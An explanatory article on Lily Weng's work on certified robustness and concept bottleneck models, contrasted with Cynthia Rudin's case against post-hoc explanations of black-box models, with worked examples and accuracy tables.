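# Lily Weng on interpretable-by-design models and post-hoc explanation

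## What Weng says trustworthy AI requires

Interpretability research studies how to find out why a machine-learning model produced a given output. This is hard for neural networks because training sets millions of numerical weights, and reading them reveals almost nothing about why the network labeled a photograph "woodpecker". Some researchers explain a network after it has been trained, while others build networks that people can understand from the start.

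Lily (Tsui-Wei) Weng is an assistant professor at UC San Diego's Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute, where she leads the Trustworthy Machine Learning Lab. She works on proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's output, and on networks that base their predictions on concepts a person can name.

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. For example, if a black box labels a photograph "red-headed woodpecker", a saliency map can colour the pixels that most affected the label. The colours may fall on the bird's head, but the viewer still has to guess whether the redness, the shape or the branch behind it mattered.

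A model is interpretable by design, or inherently interpretable, when its builders constrain its structure so that people can read its own computation, or a stated part of it. The main example in Weng's work is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), a network that first scores human-named concepts and then predicts from those scores, usually with a weighted sum called a linear layer. Suppose a CBM is labeling a photograph as a woodpecker or a magpie, and it scores "red head" at 0.9 and "black-and-white wings" at 0.8. The linear layer computes 2 × head + 1 × wings = 2.6 for the woodpecker and 1.5 × wings = 1.2 for the magpie, so the label is woodpecker. The red head contributed 1.8 of the 2.6. If the head score had been zero, the woodpecker would have scored 0.8 and the label would have been magpie. People can read the linear layer this way, but they can't see how the network got 0.9 from the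 pixels.

### Her statements from 2024 to 2026

Weng (2024) set out her view most directly in the abstract of *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning*, a talk at AAAI, a large general AI conference. She calls robust and interpretable machine learning "two vital components towards trustworthy deep learning". She uses "robust" to describe a model that keeps its prediction when someone slightly alters the input to fool it. Under interpretability, she lists a tool that describes what single neurons in a trained vision network respond to, and a CBM that needs no hand-labelled concepts.

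In April 2025 her university announced a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for a project whose title joins interpretability and robustness, "Foundations of Trustworthy Deep Learning: Interpretable Neural Network models with Robustness Guarantees". Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy* (2025) contains both the press office's wording and Weng's own. The press office comes closest to describing a programme for built-in interpretability when it promises "intrinsic, concept-level interpretability" in deep networks "by design". It also paraphrases Weng as complaining that current methods highlight input features such as pixels and fail to give a deeper understanding of how the model processes information. In her quoted words, which are more general, Weng hopes for AI that is "more interpretable and robust" and expects large-scale interpretation frameworks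 to take the field "beyond the 'black box' nature of deep learning".

ISL Colloquium's *Toward Trustworthy AI* (2025) lists three lines of work that Weng described at Stanford in July 2025. One is automated mechanistic interpretability, the study of a trained network's internal parts to learn how it produces its outputs. Another is "inherently interpretable architectures such as concept bottleneck models", and the third is a framework for testing whether descriptions of neurons are good. The list doesn't include robustness, but the talk was limited to interpretability by its subtitle. IEEE GRSS's *Toward Trustworthy AI* has a recording of a webinar with nearly the same abstract, and Underline's *Lily Weng* has a video of the AAAI talk.

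Robustness returned as a smaller topic in Weng's talks. Her abstract for a December 2025 talk, in National Taiwan University's *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), is almost the same as the one in Illinois Tech's *ECE Seminar Series* for March 2026. Weng again names three directions in interpretability, and says she will "also touch on" robustness verification, robust learning, and attacks that get language models to break their safety rules. The aim is "systems we can truly understand, align, and trust".

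The later texts from 2026 are either jointly written or institutional. Weng and seven other organizers of a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, wrote of "models that are interpretable, robust, and aligned across the full lifecycle" in ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* (2026). In October the university opened a centre to study agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions. Fox's *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* reports that Weng co-leads the centre's work on evaluating such systems, but does not quote her when describing that work.

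Weng holds that trustworthy deep learning needs both interpretability and robustness, and she regards models with built-in concepts as one good way to get the interpretability. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes much further and has argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions. Weng doesn't claim in any of her statements that people can trust only inherently interpretable models, and she also teaches and uses post-hoc methods. The spring 2026 syllabus of her course, Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute's *DSC291* (2026), has a unit on post-hoc interpretations next to one on interpretable networks. The programme in EnCORE (2026) for a February 2026 workshop that she organized with her colleague Sanjoy Dasgupta had one researcher from UC San Diego speaking on automated mechanistic interpretability and another on training inherently interpretable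 language models. The CBM without hand-labelled concepts combines the two approaches, since, according to her AAAI abstract, it relies on the lab's tool for describing the neurons of already trained networks.

### What a robustness certificate proves

Robustness is the older half of Weng's programme. It began with the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that still flip a network's prediction. Developers can test a defence by attacking it, but many defences that passed their developers' own tests later failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no input change within a stated size can alter the prediction.

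For example, suppose a model with inputs a and b answers "woodpecker" whenever the margin 3a − 2b is positive. At the point (1, 1), the margin is 1. If an adversary can move each input by at most e, the most damaging change lowers a by e and raises b by e, which reduces the margin by 3e + 2e = 5e. The margin therefore never falls below 1 − 5e, so the adversary cannot change the answer when e is below 0.2.

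This does not work directly for deep networks because their units are nonlinear. The most common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Finding the exact smallest change that flips a ReLU network's prediction is an NP-complete problem, and exact methods soon become too slow as networks grow. Fast-Lin, an algorithm that Weng and co-authors published in 2018, avoids the exact calculation by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If the number y entering a unit can range from −1 to 1, the output always lies between 0.5y and 0.5y + 0.5. A unit whose input stays on one side of zero is already linear over that range, so it needs no enclosing lines. The algorithm then works back through the layers, using the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight, until it has a linear function of the input that never exceeds the true margin.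 The remaining arithmetic is the same as in the two-input example.

The lines bound the ReLU loosely. At y = 0 the ReLU outputs exactly 0, but the lines allow anything up to 0.5, and this slack builds up from layer to layer. The size that the method certifies is therefore a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction, and may be much smaller.

Fast-Lin handled only ReLU networks with fully connected layers. In *CNN-Cert*, Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) extended the method to other activation functions and to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, including their pooling layers and shortcut connections. The new framework included Fast-Lin as a special case and ran up to 17 times faster. In 2021 Weng's group introduced SingleProp, a training method that uses an approximation of such bounds to make networks more robust.

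The CLEVER score, also from 2018, estimates the same quantity without proving it. It divides the margin by the fastest rate at which the margin can fall near the input. In the two-input example, the margin is 1 and the rate is 5 everywhere, so the score is again 0.2. In a deep network the rate varies from point to point, so CLEVER samples points around the input and estimates the highest rate using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the sample misses a point where the margin falls faster, the score comes out too high, and an attack smaller than the score can succeed. Weng accordingly lists CLEVER in her AAAI abstract as an evaluation metric, separate from the certification algorithms.

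This work is now several years old, and verifiers have improved, but network size remains the main obstacle. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that the worst-case computation for complete methods, which settle every case, still grows exponentially with the size of the network. α,β-CROWN, a current verifier that also uses linear bounds, does well on small problems. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), with 45 seconds of search per query, it ran out of time on 1% of cases for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (pictures 32 pixels square), and on 5% for TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing benchmark. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) measures several other sources of difficulty, including how small the margin is, how much slack is lost to loose bounds, and what share of units may fall on either side of zero, like the one between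 −1 and 1 above.

For larger networks there is randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a sealed unit. The method adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top two answers receive shares p_A and p_B of the votes, the winning answer cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.13. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used this method on ResNet-50, a network well beyond the digit-reading class. The guarantee is weaker in kind, however. It holds with high probability, because the shares come from sampling, and it belongs to the noisy voting procedure and not to the original network.

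### Attacks on the explanation

All of these certificates cover only the prediction. A CBM also gives the user concept scores to explain the prediction, and an attacker can target those instead. In the woodpecker example, suppose an invisible change to the photograph lowers "red head" from 0.9 to 0.4. The woodpecker label still has the higher score, 1.6 to 1.2, so a certificate for the label would be correct even though the concept scores would wrongly indicate that the bird has no red head.

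Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* that such attacks work. They searched for small pixel changes that alter the concept scores as much as possible without changing the predicted label. Their "erasure" attack removes concepts the model had found in the image, "introduction" adds concepts that were absent, and "confounding" does both. In one example, the attack on a knee X-ray raises the score for bone spurs but leaves the overall severity grade unchanged. A doctor who trusted the explanation might treat a problem the patient does not have.

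They ran the attacks on 500 test images from each of three collections: digits, birds and knee X-rays. Erasure succeeded for 62 to 67% of the targeted concepts in models that learned concepts and labels together, and for 44 to 56% in models that learned the concepts first. An ordinary adversarial attack, which ignores the concepts, removed at most 4%. The group's best defence, which adds altered images with the correct concept labels to the training data, cut erasure to 18% on digits, 23% on birds and 1% on X-rays. The improvement is large, but it was measured against the group's own attacks, and certificates were meant to replace that kind of evidence. The models were also conventional CBMs with hand-labelled concepts, so the percentages may not apply to the designs from Weng's lab.

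CBMs do resist some manipulation. *Birds look like cars* (2025) examines prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing it with stored examples, and finds that an attacker can tamper with what the prototypes stand for. The same attack fails on a CBM because its training ties each concept to labels. The paper suggests that an attacker would have to interfere earlier, for instance when a system generates and labels its concepts automatically, and cites work from Weng's lab on that point.

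An attacker can also change the predicted label by manipulating the concepts. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) calculated the smallest shift in concept scores that changes the predicted species, using 15 kinds of bird, and reports that a training penalty raised it from 0.46 to over 4,200. The second figure is hard to believe. With 312 concepts scored between 0 and 1, two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart, so a model that still tells the species apart must have a boundary within that distance.

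Zhang and colleagues tested whether a concept layer makes a classifier's labels more stable. They compared a standard classifier with a CBM built on the same backbone, the pretrained network that turns an image into features. Their bird images came from a generator whose concepts an experimenter can switch on and off, a method Weng's lab had published in 2025. On birds, the CBM changed its label more often than the standard model at every level of disturbance, but only the difference with five concepts switched remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, both models hardly ever changed their label. The group concludes that interpretability does not by itself bring robustness, which supports Weng's habit of listing the two as separate components.

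The certificates in that study again cover the label. Certifying the explanation looks feasible in principle, since "red head" is also an output of the network, and linear bounds could show that its score stays above 0.5 for every small change to the photograph. Weng's lab has the components for such a model, and the title of her NSF project comes close to describing it. Neither her AAAI abstract nor the nine papers she listed at Stanford include a concept bottleneck model with a certificate, though one may exist elsewhere in the lab's work.

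## Explaining a black box afterwards: Rudin's objections and Weng's

An explanation can be wrong even when nobody has attacked it, especially a post-hoc explanation, which may misdescribe the model. Rudin and Weng object mostly to three post-hoc methods: LIME, SHAP and saliency maps.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Suppose the black box computes x² and the input is 3. LIME will return roughly 6x − 9, the straight line that touches the curve at x = 3. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the black box 9.61, but at 0 the line gives −9 and the black box 0.

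SHAP takes the gap between a prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the input features. Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 for applicants who have both a job and savings, and 0 for everyone else. If half of all applicants have a job and half have savings, independently, the average output is 0.25. For an applicant with both, SHAP splits the remaining 0.75 equally, assigning 0.375 each to the job and the savings. A second model that adds 0.75 for a job, adds 0.75 for savings and subtracts 0.5 gives this applicant the same score and the same SHAP values. But someone with a job and no savings scores 0 on the first model and 0.25 on the second, a difference that the first applicant's SHAP values don't show.

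LIME and the general form of SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs. Saliency maps usually need access to the network itself, because they measure how quickly its output changes as each pixel changes.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should replace black boxes used for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining them. Her first objection concerns faithfulness. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model, often called a surrogate, that imitates the black box. If the surrogate matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which those are.

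A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate may use race even if COMPAS does not.

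Rudin next objects that an accurate explanation can leave out what matters. She shows two saliency maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label is. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see the similarity. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says that the price of a house came from the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how.

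She also argues that complicated models invite human error. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. For 130 independent entries, the figure is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. However, many of those entries do not affect the risk score. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, COMPAS's owner, equivant, says that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the others concern a defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of 137 variables, but answer that courts should perhaps not collect the rest, since some are as private as whether a person's mother was ever arrested. At the same error rate, a mistake would reach the score in 23% of cases with 26 inputs and 6% with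 six.

COMPAS is also an awkward example because Rudin says it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, which makes it a black box because of secrecy, not complexity. It therefore supports her case against proprietary scores better than her case against explaining neural networks. The secrecy can still affect judges' decisions. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see this doesn't know whether to adjust for it.

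### Accuracy and the policy proposal

Courts might still accept these problems if black boxes were more accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, and offers a three-rule model as evidence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS.

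An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin and colleagues write that the list's merit is that anyone can see what it computes and criticize it, but they do not recommend that courts use it.

Rudin argues that such results occur because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and a large set is likely to include some simple ones. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) summarizes her April 2026 keynote, in which she added that noisy outcomes make the set larger. If two people with identical records have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly, and extra complexity can do little to improve the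 predictions.

This argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and prior offences. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) accepts it for tables but not for images or text. Even with tables, an interpretable model can perform slightly worse than a black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The black box scored 0.917, an interpretable additive model 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP explanations of the black box 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performs well, but acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could also score well.

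Rudin would object that the comparison uses fixed datasets. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when her team read the models, found errors in the data and corrected them. That is good evidence for using readable models during development, but it doesn't show that an interpretable model will always match a black box's accuracy.

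Rudin's policy proposal allows for this uncertainty. Regulators would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions when there is an interpretable model that performs as well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. In a later interview, Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, she similarly said policymakers should keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions "unless there's a compelling reason".

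### Does an explanation have to be wrong?

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds for a surrogate of the whole model, unless the surrogate is good enough to replace it, but is too strong for explanations of a single prediction. A ReLU network is exactly linear around almost any input, until one of its units crosses zero. Within that region its gradient gives an exact formula, yet nobody could use the formula in place of the network. The region may be tiny, however, and LIME's altered copies of the input can easily fall outside it. Surrogates do go wrong in practice. *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025) describes tests in which methods such as SHAP and LIME often gave importance to less relevant features.

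The claim is even weaker against methods that examine the network's own parts. The statement "this neuron responds to red feathers" describes one part of the network rather than imitating its predictions, so it can be true without making the network redundant. Such descriptions can still be wrong. For example, Rudin and colleagues reproduce the case of a neuron that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings, which the label "dining table" would misdescribe. Rudin's argument does not rule out these descriptions in advance, so researchers have to test each one.

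An internal method also has to add to what an evaluator learns by questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) proves a limit on how much such a method can add when the goal is to predict the model's output. If the model's own account already reveals its decision rule, an internal method can improve those predictions only a little.

### Do explanations or readable models help people?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues, against Rudin, that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgment, and scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists using an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they saw saliency maps. The radiologists became better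 at overruling the system when it was wrong, a benefit Rudin doubts.

But better decisions do not prove that the explanation conveyed anything true. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with help from an AI system. LIME heatmaps of the important words improved their accuracy, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. As Hatherley and colleagues report it, the radiology result compares saliency maps with no maps, so it does not show how much random maps would have helped.

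Readable models need the same kind of test, and they have not always passed. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction, which was the same for everyone. Those who saw the weights of a two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight features, although following it would have made them more accurate.

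The last apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued the apartment far too highly. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices, but the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual. They suspect that the visible weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

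The participants were laypeople recruited online, and none saw a black box with a post-hoc explanation, so the experiments can't show which of the two approaches works better. They are evidence against assuming that a person who can read a model will notice its mistakes. The engineers in Rudin's best example, the power grid, knew the equipment and had time to question the model, but a busy judge may be more like the participants.

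### How Weng's position differs

Weng's published objections are much shorter. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, says that LIME and SHAP rest on local approximations and so are "not always accurate". It adds that explanations in terms of pixels may leave people with a lot of subjective analysis to do. Weng makes a similar complaint about pixels in the university's announcement of her NSF grant. These objections overlap with Rudin's first two, but Weng and her co-authors use them only to introduce a new method. She and Rudin do not appear to have debated each other publicly, so the comparison below is an outsider's reading of their separate work.

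Rudin limits her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says that black boxes are generally fine for advertising, or for outlining organs in scans that a person will check. Weng's programme covers deep learning in general. She tells the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute that the need is urgent in healthcare, transportation and criminal justice, but proposes no rule for those fields.

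They disagree more clearly about accuracy. Rudin and colleagues list the original concept bottleneck model, from 2020, among image models that gain interpretability without losing accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues write that concept bottleneck models are often significantly less accurate than standard networks, especially on complex datasets, and present their own model as a remedy. Their model narrowed the gap but still scored below the standard network on all five of their image datasets. For images, this evidence fits Weng's description of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as an engineering problem better than Rudin's description of it as a myth.

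Their ideas of an interpretable model are closer than this suggests. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models that people can follow completely to models with only a light constraint, such as a requirement that predicted risk rise with age. For images, her lab developed prototype networks, which select patches of the training images during training, for example the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each patch, then adds up the weighted similarities to score each species. The patches and similarities are part of the actual computation, but an ordinary neural network extracts the features being compared. A user can see that the network matched two heads without knowing why it scored them as similar, and the backbone of Weng's CBMs imposes a similar limit.

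Rudin's lab also developed concept whitening, the only work from her lab that Oikarinen and colleagues mention when they survey other approaches. It adjusts a layer of the network so that the layer's axes are uncorrelated and each chosen concept lines up with its own axis. This is meant to make all the information about a concept pass through one place. Rudin and colleagues point out that a CBM doesn't guarantee this, because it can score every concept correctly while the scores remain entangled with one another.

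Rudin also cares more about small models than Weng does, at least for tables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The label-free CBM uses 25 to 35 concepts for each class. In the apartment experiments, people were already worst at predicting the model's output when they saw eight weights. Concepts may be easier to take in than numbers, but the comparison suggests an exact explanation can still be too long to use.

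Rudin is stricter than Weng about tools that explain finished models. She would rename most post-hoc explanations "summaries of predictions", and she and her colleagues say that an interpretable model doesn't need LIME or SHAP. But she accepts black boxes as a step towards something better. INFORMS reports that her team studied a black-box model for predicting breast cancer and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They then built a much simpler model around that signal, and it performed nearly as well. Weng uses post-hoc tools more routinely, even to train the concept layer of her label-free CBM.

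Rudin's programme does not currently cover large language models. She told AIhub that "we currently have no idea" how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Weng's lab has nevertheless built language models with concept layers.

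## Concept bottleneck models for images: accuracy, leakage and what stays opaque

Weng's lab built its first concept layers for image classifiers. Labelling concepts by hand is slow and expensive, so the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues uses two existing AI models instead. According to the group, it was the first CBM to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

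### How the label-free CBM converts a network

The conversion starts with a trained backbone and has four steps. First, the researchers ask GPT-3, a language model, to propose concepts for each class: the features that best identify it, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then remove concepts that are too long, repeat one another, seem absent from the training images or practically name a class. Without these filters, one model gave its three largest weights for "automobile" to "cars", "car" and "a car", which only restate the class.

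CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, then scores every training image against every concept. These scores replace the human labels.

In the third step, the researchers fit the concept layer to CLIP's scores. Each concept has a unit that computes a weighted sum of the backbone's features. Training adjusts the weights until the unit's output rises and falls with CLIP's score across the training images. The comparison standardizes both sets of numbers and cubes them, so images that show the concept strongly matter most (2 becomes 8, while 0.5 becomes 0.125). The researchers drop any concept whose unit still matches CLIP poorly.

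Finally, a linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. A penalty during training pushes most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 for each class. Such a layer is called sparse. For an image x, the contribution of concept j to class i is

contribution = W_ij × f_j(x),

where W_ij is the weight and f_j(x) is the concept score, standardized so that 0 is the average over the training images. A concept's absence can therefore count in favour of a class. If "a rosy breast" has a weight of −0.4 for the red-headed woodpecker and a photograph scores −1 on it, the missing rosy breast adds 0.4. The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the class score, so this step has none of the approximation error that Rudin criticizes in surrogates.

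### Accuracy and editing

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the label-free CBM with the standard network and with a sparse version of that network, which has the same limit on weights as the CBM but uses the original features instead of concepts.

| Dataset | Standard network | Sparse standard network | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
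| CUB (200 bird species) | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, sparsity alone lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and the concepts lower it by another 2.4. On CIFAR-100, the CBM beats the sparse standard network by almost 7 points. The group's claim that the CBM does not reduce accuracy compared with the sparse network holds for three of the five datasets. Removing the sparsity penalty raises ImageNet accuracy to 74.09%, but then the ten largest contributions account for almost none of a decision.

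The model is less accurate, but people can repair its final layer by hand. It once labelled a hamper as a shopping basket, although it had correctly scored the image high on "made of rope or string". The researchers raised that concept's weight for "hamper" and lowered it for "shopping basket" by the same amount. For example, if the wrong class leads by 1 and the concept score is 2, changing each weight by 0.25 closes the gap by 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1, so a slightly larger change puts "hamper" ahead.

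Five such edits changed 10 of the layer's 4.5 million weights, 34,550 of which were non-zero. They fixed 38 predictions and broke 17, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. This small gain is probably slightly overstated, because the group chose helpful edits and reported their effect using the same validation images. But the edits show that a person can find a fault in the final layer, change it and count the side effects.

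### Below the concept layer

Such repairs don't work when the concept scores themselves are wrong. The ImageNet model once labelled a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because it gave the concept "a hat" a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the label for this image but did not prevent the same mistake on others. Oikarinen and colleagues say they can't easily fix the cause because the network up to the concept layer is "mostly a black box".

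The group also concedes that the concept list may lack something important, such as a fine pattern that separates two species of snake but is hard to put into words, and that the method depends on how well CLIP handles the subject. For specialized fields such as medicine, where CLIP may do poorly but experts have already labelled concepts, the group recommends methods that use those labels.

The explanations also depend on GPT-3's somewhat random answers. When the group generated the ImageNet concepts again, accuracy barely changed, from 71.95% to 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind a given decision could be quite different. Each explanation may be true of its own model, but it isn't necessarily the only good reason for the label.

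The group tested the concept names by asking online workers about all 4,505 concept units in the ImageNet model. Workers saw the ten images that scored highest for a unit and judged whether its name fitted them. They said it did in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for ordinary neurons named by the lab's description tool. But a unit's ten top-scoring images are weak evidence of how it behaves on other images, and the final layer uses its scores on those too.

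### Random concepts can replace real ones

Concept scores can follow the concepts they are named after and still carry other predictive information, a problem called information leakage. Suppose two species both have red heads, but the model tends to give one a "red head" score of 0.91 and the other 0.93. A person would read both scores as "yes", but the final layer could use the difference to tell the species apart.

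Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how far it can go. They considered a concept layer with random, untrained weights, so that its k "concepts" mean nothing. The backbone supplies d features, and an ordinary linear classifier with weights w uses those features directly. The theorem limits the average squared error E(k) of the best linear imitation of that classifier built on the random concepts:

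E(k) ≤ λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With no concepts, the bound is λ_max‖w‖². With k = d/4 concepts, it falls to three quarters of that, because k random directions capture on average k/d of ‖w‖².

The error reaches zero at k = d because the random concepts then determine the features. Take two features, a and b, and two meaningless concepts, P = 2a + b and Q = a + b. A classifier that needs a − b can compute it as 2P − 3Q. With d features, d random concepts give d equations that almost surely have a single solution. The label-free CBM for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts computed from 2,048 features, well past k = d.

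Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* by changing the concept names. The label-free CBM's concept layer and final layer are both linear, so together they are equivalent to a single linear layer. Linear CBMs of this kind still scored over 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet when the group trained them with random strings or terms from Roman law as concepts. When the researchers put a nonlinear step inside the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

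Limiting how many concepts each class can use makes it harder to rebuild the original classifier. In the two-feature example, a − b needs both P and Q, so a class that may use only one of them cannot compute it. Tapli and colleagues' claim that the linear concept layer is "mathematically redundant" is therefore too strong for a sparse model.

### Five concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues measure that limit with the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with non-zero weight per output class. With C classes and k concepts,

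NEC = (1/C) · Σ_i Σ_j 1{W_ij ≠ 0},

where the last term is 1 for a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise. Three classes that use 2, 3 and 10 concepts have an NEC of 5. The group recommends comparing CBMs at the same NEC, and uses 5 as a number that people can easily check.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, also changes how the concept layer learns, using an object detector's output instead of CLIP's scores. A language model again proposes concepts for each class, and the detector, Grounding DINO, draws a box around each one it finds in the training images. Concepts it never finds are dropped, which removes non-visual ones such as "loud music", which the label-free CBM had used. On bird images, the detector found about 97% of the concepts that human annotators had marked, but on average about 28% of its detections were wrong.

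The results at an NEC of 5 were as follows, with the untrained layer in the "random" column.

| Dataset and backbone | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, network trained on birds | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |

VLG-CBM wins every comparison, and on birds with the first backbone it comes within a point of the standard network's 76.70%. But in that row, meaningless concepts score 15 points above the label-free CBM and only 7 below VLG-CBM. This is probably because the backbone had already learned to separate these 200 species, so even random mixtures of its features carry a lot of information about the species. A low NEC reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and how much remains depends on the backbone.

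The group also tested whether it is safe to show users only the five most important concepts. Keeping the five largest weights per class and deleting the rest changed 49.21% of the label-free CBM's decisions on CUB, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because VLG-CBM already used about five weights per class and the label-free CBM had no such limit. The result is a good reason not to show only five concepts when a model uses thirty, but the test didn't measure whether the five concepts mean what their names suggest.

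### Labels that give away the class

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found leakage in VLG-CBM that a low NEC cannot prevent. To save computation, VLG-CBM runs the detector for a concept only on images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If the language model proposed "red head" only for woodpeckers, red-headed birds of other species in the training data don't receive that label, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning to recognize woodpeckers.

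The group replaced every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza" and ran VLG-CBM's published code. On CUB, the resulting model came close to the standard network's accuracy while relying on only one or two concepts per prediction. When the researchers had the detector look for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both random and real concepts. With real names, accuracy was 69.12% when about five concepts accounted for 95% of each decision. This way of counting concepts differs slightly from NEC, so the drop from VLG-CBM's 75.79% is approximate.

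De Santis and colleagues conclude that the original VLG-CBM is "effectively a black-box", and they leave it out of their main comparison. They were promoting a rival model, but their experiment is simple and their explanation convincing. At the least, VLG-CBM's high accuracy is no longer good evidence that its concepts match their names. Checking every concept in every image would fix the labels, but the group estimates that doing this for ImageNet would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

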